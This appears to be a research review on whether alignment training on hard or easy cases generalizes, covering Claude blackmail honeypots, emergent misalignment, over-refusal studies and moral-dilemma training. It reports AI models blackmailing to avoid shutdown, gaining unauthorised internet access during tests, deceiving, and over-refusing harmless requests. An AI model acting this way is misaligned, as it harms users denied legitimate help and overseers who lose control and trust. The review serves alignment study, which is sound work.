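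To produce the conversations, Claude first invented situations based on its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. It drafted and revised the users' messages, then wrote responses under extra instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Skipping the revision of the users' messages raised misbehaviour to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to Claude's original rate.

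This makes it harder to credit the advice format. Responses to the imitation honeypots also came from a model with extra instructions but had no final rewriting, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, compared with 19% for advice without rewriting. The honeypot dataset was about ten times larger, which may account for the difference. Still, the results suggest that carefully written advice is very efficient, though much of that efficiency may come from the careful writing. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would help measure how much the writing contributes.

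### Difficulty and distance from the test

Easy-to-hard generalization concerns difficulty, but Kutasov and colleagues mainly studied distance, or how much the training situations differ from those in the test. Difficulty and distance can vary independently. The question about whether to return a wallet is easy and the one about the power grid is difficult, but both are far from the blackmail scenario.

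The advice conversations were difficult by design. The researchers asked for moderately high-stakes problems, and their guidance for improving the prompts praised the ones that put the model in a hard position. The success of this data therefore shows that good conduct can transfer from one kind of difficult situation to another. It doesn't show that plain cases would have been enough, because there was no comparison with easy ethical advice:

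| | Plain cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude advises a user | not tested | about 1% |
| Claude acts as an agent | not tested | 1% to 15% |

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Claude could write the same amount of advice for people with straightforward problems, such as an employee who has been overpaid and wonders whether to mention it. The responses would go through the same rewriting, with the same attention to reasons. If a model trained on these conversations did as well on the honeypots and the audit as one trained on hard cases, that would be strong evidence that hard cases aren't needed.

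The advice dataset was also closer to the test than its form suggests, because the values involved were fairly similar. To generate it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and then asked for relevant principles and for situations that would test them. The power-grid conversation has nothing to do with blackmail, but it concerns whether automated systems should act without human approval, and an AI that resists being shut down raises much the same issue.

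Even so, the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to avoid training models under temptation. The honeypots violate one of the three conditions for easy training to suffice, because Claude's own goals give it a reason to misbehave in them. Training on advice conversations, where Claude had nothing to gain from recommending the wrong thing, still almost eliminated misconduct in the honeypots.

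One plausible explanation is that the conversations did contain pressure, but on the user. Suppose a manager asks Claude whether an urgent deadline justifies skipping a safety review. If Claude explains why it doesn't, the training text includes an explanation of how little weight the deadline deserves. The lesson will carry over if Claude gives its own deadlines the same weight it gives other people's. Humans often fail to do this, but Claude seems to have done better, at least in simulated situations.

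In a quoted response to the blackmail scenario after the advice training, Claude considers five options, including blackmail. It rejects blackmail as manipulative, accepts that the company's leaders have the right to change their priorities, and decides to comply. It adds that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down should be shut down. Claude is applying to itself much the same argument it might make to a user.

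Another possibility is that the training made Claude better at recognizing tests. Kutasov and colleagues partly guard against this by using models whose pretraining ended before the 2025 post appeared, so the pretraining data could not have included the blackmail scenario. But a model could still infer that it may be in a test, because a real company is unlikely to leave proof of an affair in the inbox of an AI it is about to shut down.

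One result supports practice under pressure. In some imitation honeypots, the researchers put an instruction to stop at nothing, which makes misbehaviour more likely, before highly ethical responses. Training Claude on these examples reduced misbehaviour more than training without the instruction. Like Aristotle's soldier, Claude was practising on hard cases. But the scenarios were modelled on the test, so the benefit might not extend far beyond similar situations.

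### Documents and stories instead of cases

The researchers also generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents discussing Claude's constitution, and trained a base model on them as if they were more pretraining text. They then used a small set of ordinary conversations to teach the model to chat. Training on more than 300 million tokens of these documents, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large collection with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs cut it from 65% to 19%.

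These rates are for blackmail alone and come from models with less safety training than the finished Claude Sonnet 4, so we can't compare the 19% directly with the 1% after advice training. The improvement was continuing at about 350 million tokens.

An experiment with about 12,000 stories provides the best evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* that undramatic examples can help in dramatic situations. The stories showed characters setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in difficult conversations, and described what the characters were thinking. None of the stories targeted the honeypots, and many were about challenging conversations with users. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour on the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

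Staying calm with a rude customer is much easier than accepting one's own shutdown, so this looks like easy-to-hard generalization of a disposition. But the researchers didn't grade the stories by difficulty or compare easy stories with hard ones. They are also unsure why the stories worked. The attention to psychological health may have mattered, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

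Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. The researchers suspect that a model learns facts mainly from pretraining text, whereas question-and-answer training may teach it that its character tends to make things up. The experimental models that remembered the constitution better also did better on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct independently.

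The training also left a gap between the beliefs a model reported as Claude's and those it reported as its own. High-quality conversations didn't close this gap, which remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that can predict exactly what Claude would do may therefore not fully identify with Claude.

The researchers also tested whether later reinforcement learning would erase these improvements. They further trained four versions of a smaller Claude model on harmless behaviour. The versions that had first been trained on constitution documents and good conversations kept their advantage throughout.

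Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports related results from teaching models the content of a specification like the constitution before the usual alignment training. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another, according to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The later alignment training also needed roughly 10 to 60 times less data. If explaining the principles first makes each example more useful, a developer may need fewer examples of every kind, including hard ones.

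### The same requests in more varied settings

Kutasov and colleagues tested variety more directly in reinforcement learning. Their basic training environments were mostly simple chats containing harmful requests or attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. For the varied version, they kept the user's message and added tool descriptions and longer background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model never had to act on its own.

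Scores on the honeypots improved faster when training included these environments. The post describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction, but as small but significant in its detailed results. The second description seems safer. Any effect is surprising, given that the tools did nothing.

Since the requests stayed the same, the benefit probably came mostly from variety. Some of the new background instructions made the cases harder by describing circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. But mentioning a tool makes the training more like the setting in which an agent works, without making the request harder to refuse. A change of setting was also a serious obstacle in the planning experiments described earlier. A developer with a limited budget might do better to put plain cases in many settings than to write harder cases for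 the same chat window.

### Bad conduct that spreads from simple examples

Research on emergent misalignment shows that conduct learned in simple cases sometimes affects conduct elsewhere, which weakens the case for training on hard ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on responses containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

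Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational code was still flawed, but supplying it was reasonable. The models therefore seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code, and acted like that assistant elsewhere. This fits the finding that Claude learned more from reasons than from good actions alone.

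Giving someone flawed code without telling them is clearly wrong, so the result shows that training on plain cases can change a model's disposition broadly. This supports part of the challenge to hard-case training. However, the bad conduct spread to general questions that put no pressure on the models and gave them nothing to gain by behaving badly. A developer needs good conduct to spread to situations where the model has something to lose by behaving well.

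Later studies have reproduced the effect and found that it varies a lot. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training GPT-4o on insecure code raised its deception score by 23.1 percentage points, more than any other measure. The study cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in all four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two much larger Qwen models. Some of this disagreement may come from measurement, since an average score can fall without any answer becoming bad enough to count as misaligned.

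*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that started out better aligned tended to show larger declines in alignment. Those models may simply have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, and they also had more room to decline, so the result isn't necessarily a worrying sign that good character is fragile.

The spread is also uneven within a single model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) call it "broad (yet uneven)" across test questions. They used a model's internal activity before the training to partly predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterward. So a few examples may change the overall direction of a model's conduct, while pretraining and earlier fine-tuning influence where the change shows up. Good conduct may spread just as unevenly, and a good average could then hide situations where the model still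 behaves badly.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a narrower effect with Llama 3.3 70B. After fine-tuning on artificial transcripts of an agent using tools, the model leaked confidential information more often in a honeypot. It blackmailed people less than 3% of the time, and it never schemed or pretended to be aligned in separate tests. Removing the harmful actions from the training transcripts made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues had found that selecting transcripts for good actions did little to improve Claude. In both experiments, the model must have learned from something in the transcripts besides the final action.

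Training on good principles can also have side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on three versions of a constitution. None of the models became seriously misaligned in general conversation or blackmailed anyone. But a judge found subtler misalignment in 15.0% of answers for one version, 32.5% for another and 40.5% for the version the study calls value-grounded, compared with 1.0% for the open model gpt-oss-20b. These figures include answers flagged as politically sensitive, so they may overstate the misconduct. Even so, they give reason not to assume that a model trained on values will always behave better than one trained on bare rules.

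### Good conduct that fails to spread

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, a different Anthropic team, which studies the internals of Claude models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment counts against assuming that dispositions spread to other contexts on their own.

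Lindsey's account and the results from Kutasov and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, 10,000 good examples hardly helped even on very similar tests. They then tried many variants of the training data and kept those that improved the honeypot scores. Their best result shows that alignment training can generalize well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Because they used the honeypot scores to choose the data, the honeypots were not completely independent tests of the advice dataset, which makes its good result on the broader audit more important.

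Another group had more success with a similar search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get around safeguards. For each problem, the agents proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour at a time and tried to improve its scores on public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to work.

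All ten problems were already well understood and easy to measure, and each fix only had to carry over to other tests of the same problem. A fix that reduces deception on one benchmark and also in a long conversation has generalized, but that is a smaller step than going from advice about a power grid to refusing blackmail. Chen and colleagues didn't compare easy training cases with hard ones either.

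The published blackmail scenario is no longer very useful for settling the question. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated it with newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none carried out the blackmail. The study concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. Haiku 4.5 is an especially poor test of generalization because Anthropic trained it on imitation honeypots. Newer models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the scenario.

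Real incidents are harder to prepare for. In three incidents in the summer of 2026, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in the test environment connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during another test, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests, the models were intentionally running without their usual cyber safeguards.

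Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. By May 2026, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably been through such training. These models were trying to finish an assigned task, much like the agent with a deadline and a safety log, and nobody was threatening to shut them down.

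## Experiments on borderline requests and moral dilemmas

The honeypots tempted models to do something clearly wrong. In everyday use, a model more often has to work out whether a request is wrong at all. For example, a programmer who asks "how do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program. If a model refuses because of the word "kill", it is making a mistake researchers call over-refusal, which means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

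Such requests make a good test of hard-case training because almost everyone agrees on the answers, and researchers can count both the requests a model wrongly refuses and those it wrongly answers.

### What models learn from clear-cut requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the early open model LLaMA on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 unsafe requests, most of them answered with a refusal. A typical unsafe request was for a guide to breaking into a house. Adding 500 to 1,000 of these examples made the model much safer, but with 2,000 it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test questions.

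The test questions came from an early version of XSTest, a collection of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the model refused such requests because its training data contained too few examples like them. They also found that training on unsafe questions protected the model less against unsafe instructions than training on instructions did.

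In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using about 40,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones. The model's refusal rate for such requests rose from 9% to 85%. On three broader safety benchmarks, its rate of unsafe responses fell from 26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe questions in XSTest, up from 2%.

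This model had learned to refuse anything that sounded alarming. As with honesty and kindness earlier, the training cases could not rule this out. A developer who tested the model only on harmful requests would wrongly conclude that its training had generalized very well.

### Adding harmless requests that look harmful

Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data may do little to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help retrieving documents from one legally. A version of Llama 3 refused fewer than 4% of these rewritten requests before it was fine-tuned on the harmful requests alone,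 and all of them afterward.

The paper then compares two ways of adding harmless examples. With about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 96% of the grade-school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, compared with 1% when only 248 of the harmless versions were used. On Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, it refused 57% with the general instructions and 21% with the harmless versions. The paper describes the improved rates as below the model's original level, but its own results show that the original rate on Koala was 5%.

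The 248 examples were effective because they were similar to the harmful requests. When GPT-4o rewrote them to be less similar, the refusal rate on Koala rose to 55%, and it reached 60% with versions that were even less similar.

López-Ávila and colleagues similarly rewrote harmful political requests as harmless ones on the same subject. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of these to the training data, then tested the model on 1,539 new pairs of harmful and harmless requests. It refused about 440 fewer of the harmless requests, but also about 60 fewer of the harmful ones.

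Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, produced borderline requests on a larger scale. One language model wrote requests that sounded dangerous but weren't, and another tried to judge whether they were actually unsafe. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a separate group refused it. They ended up with about 15,000 training examples and a human-checked test set of 1,100. The training answers distinguish a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, help with the safe reading, and explain the problem with the unsafe one.

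Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* training examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama 3 8B's success rate on the *FalseReject* test from 57% to 99%. "Success" includes partial answers that leave out anything risky. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests from other researchers, the rate rose only from 45% to 65%. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning the style of the *FalseReject* requests.

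The same study tested 29 existing models, and the larger ones did not always refuse less. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters fully answered 78% of the borderline requests, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion fully answered 56%. The larger model is surely better at understanding what people mean, so its refusals seem to come more from its disposition than from a lack of ability.

### Changing the answers instead of the requests

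Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reduced over-refusal without adding borderline requests to the training data. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions and the same 256 harmful requests each time, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. These answers contained a standard apology followed by reasons, only the apology, or only the reasons.

After training on apologies with reasons, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless requests and would not, for example, explain how to blow up a balloon. It properly answered 48% after training on apologies alone and 71% after training on reasons alone. When the reasons named the specific act that made the request harmful, the figure was 80%.

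Explaining why an action is wrong also helped in *Teaching Claude Why*, but here reasons did not help when they followed an apology. The problem seems to be the fixed opening, which a model can learn to produce as soon as it sees an alarming word. Even opening with "Thank you for asking!" and then giving reasons brought the rate down to 44%.

The table shows how each change affected errors in both directions. The studies used different tests and definitions of refusal, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

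| Study and model | Change in training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | about 5,000 harmless counterparts added | 33% → 4% | 8% → 12% |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 248 close harmless requests instead of 22,000 general ones | 57% → 21% | 1% → 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 1,300 borderline requests added | 43% → 1% | 5% → 4% |
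| Kim and Kim, Llama 3.1 8B | apologies removed from the answers | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |

### Is it difficulty that helps?

A request about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet is easy for a person to judge but hard for a model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a burglary. Such requests are difficult in the sense that Kordi and colleagues used, because models get them wrong. The experiments support training on cases close to a boundary, on both sides of it, but give little support to training on cases that people find difficult.

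This also makes the training data easier to label correctly, since hardly anyone would dispute the answer to the filing-cabinet request.

The ratio of toxic requests to harmless look-alikes in the training data also affects the result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with the number of look-alikes fixed at 250 and varied the number of toxic requests. The model did best with two to three times as many toxic requests as look-alikes, and worse with equal numbers or five times as many.

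One result in *FalseReject* is harder to explain solely by which requests the training covered. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on worked reasoning about general problems, which left the models willing to help with almost anything. Llama 3 8B safely handled only 17% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After the researchers added borderline but harmless requests to the training data, it safely handled 100%. The model generalized from subtle cases to plain ones, apparently by applying the training answers' explanations of what would make each request unsafe.

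None of these studies varied how hard the requests are for people while keeping their similarity to harmful requests constant. That comparison would show whether human difficulty has an effect apart from similarity. It would need to include requests that divide people, such as many requests for political persuasion. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation is up to whoever deploys the model. A high score on their pairs means that the model follows that choice, whether or not it is a good one.

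### The hard questions in ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced ETHICS, a large collection of short scenarios for testing moral judgement about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. It has an ordinary test set and a hard one. The researchers built the hard set with adversarial filtering, which favours items that trained models tend to get wrong.

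The best model in the original paper, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71% on the ordinary set and 48% on the hard one. The hard set was made of items that models get wrong, so scores on it would be lower whatever the reason for the errors. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model failed to generalize from easy moral cases to hard ones. The study also didn't compare training on easy items with training on hard ones, so its results don't show whether harder training would have helped.

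The filtered items need not be morally harder either. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoided scenarios on which people disagree, so neither set consists of dilemmas. Suppose someone in an item tells his sister that a restaurant has closed so that she will come home to her surprise party. A small model might label this wrong because it involves a lie, while almost any adult would see that it's fine. Like the question about the rolling ball, the item is difficult because of the model's limited understanding. ALBERT was a small language model even for its time, and its errors are a poor guide to which items are hard for current models.

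### Training on conflicts of duty

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) object that models can rely on superficial cues in benchmarks like ETHICS, where the task is to label a short scenario. They wanted models to weigh duties against each other and defend their conclusions, so they trained one on dilemmas. Of the experiments in this section, theirs most directly tests training on cases that are hard in the ordinary sense.

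They took the dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large version of Google's Gemma 4 found 185 possible conflicts and translated each into logic, with a premise $P$ describing the situation and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A program then checked three conditions:

1. $P$ and $D_1$ can both hold.
2. $P$ and $D_2$ can both hold.
3. $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all hold.

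A conflict that meets all three conditions has no compromise that satisfies both duties. Of the 185 conflicts, 156 met the conditions. The researchers combined each of these 156 with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics, to produce 780 prompts.

A small version of Gemma 4 wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgements per prompt. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the arguments that won more comparisons. The model received no reward for reaching a particular conclusion, because the researchers had no list of correct ones.

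They tested the model on three existing benchmarks and compared the training with a much simpler method, putting four chosen examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Original model | After dilemma training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
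| sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training on moral dilemmas made the model more decisive, and its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios depended less on the order of the options. It used "must" and "should" much more often. But it also got slightly worse at understanding fables and became more likely to accept a user's framing. For example, if a man writes that his wife is selfish for taking a job in another city and asks how to make her stay, a model that accepts his framing offers tactics without questioning whether she is selfish.

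The absolute rates of accepting the user's framing are unreliable because the two graders differed widely. For the original version of the small model, the rate was 5.2% when the small model graded its own responses and 54.3% when the larger Gemma graded them. Both graders found an increase after training, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

Practice at giving verdicts on dilemmas made those verdicts more consistent, but it did not make the model more consistent in general. When the model judged which of two arguments written by people was better, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

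### Where the side effects came from

These side effects can't be attributed to the dilemmas alone. The reward favoured necessity words such as "must" more than any other feature of style, and it did not penalise a model for accepting a false premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to use whatever premises are in the prompt. Training on invented dilemmas instead of literary ones produced much the same pattern.

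The experiment did not include a model trained on plain moral cases with the same reward, which might have become just as decisive and just as pliable. The researchers also trained only one small model, once in each configuration, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs.

Hard cases can still cause side effects indirectly, by leaving the developer without a reliable way to score attempts. A developer can reward the right answer in a plain case, but in a real dilemma has to reward something else, such as how good the argument sounds to a judge.

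The logical check may have introduced another problem by selecting only conflicts in which the model had to abandon one duty. Many real conflicts allow a compromise. The nurse whose patient asks how long she has left could first ask the patient how much she wants to know. A model that practises only on conflicts without compromises might stop looking for compromises, though the study didn't test for this. The program also checked only the story's translation into logic, which could not express that one duty matters more than the other.

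The four examples in the last column, taken from clear-cut scenarios and everyday advice posts, made the model's verdicts on ambiguous scenarios more consistent than the dilemma training did. This suggests that the original model could already give consistent verdicts and mostly needed prompting. The result is a modest case of easy-to-hard generalization. The examples also had drawbacks, as the model accepted the user's framing far more often and declared 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, compared with 5 originally.

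### The same story, told differently

Factors other than the order of the options can also change a model's moral verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to decide who was at fault, then altered the posts and asked again.

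Small edits, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the models' ordinary inconsistency, because they gave differing verdicts on about 8% of unedited posts when judging each one three times. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Some of that effect may come from the instructions, which the researchers adapted to each way of telling the story.

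In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models decided that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with a statement that he had done nothing wrong. With that change, three of the models blamed him.

Verdicts were least stable in cases where blame was unclear. Verdicts that someone other than the narrator was at fault changed 9% of the time, while verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time by one count in the paper and 30% by another.

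The models' verdicts also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Asking for an explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the models only the post, with no request to assign blame, 55% of verdicts changed. This last figure is less reliable because another model had to infer the verdicts from free-form advice, and two people who tried to do the same agreed only 66% of the time.

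van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question affects verdicts more than anything else they varied. That comparison isn't quite fair. For the format tests, they chose equal numbers of posts from four categories of verdict, which gave the unstable categories much more weight than they had in the full collection. The safer conclusion is that format and point of view both matter a great deal when blame is unclear.

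Models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across formats. Their verdicts on a post agreed 76% of the time when their written reasoning showed no rechecking in any format, and 38% of the time when it showed rechecking in every format. The rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement, since a difficult post would produce both.

This instability makes hard-case training difficult to evaluate. Suppose one model blames the narrator in 40% of dilemmas and another, trained on harder cases, does so in 45%. Changing the question format could easily shift a single model's rate by that much. A fair comparison would test both models in several formats and from several points of view. Even then, a changed verdict isn't always a mistake, because two verdicts may be equally reasonable when the considerations are nearly balanced.

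### Scoring reasoning when there is no agreed answer

When thoughtful people disagree about the answer, as in the case of the nurse and her patient, accuracy only measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. *MOREBENCH* (2025) scores the reasoning instead. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether a response identifies the relevant considerations and weighs the trade-offs. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. A developer could use such criteria to compare how models trained on easy cases and models trained on hard cases reason, but not how they behave.
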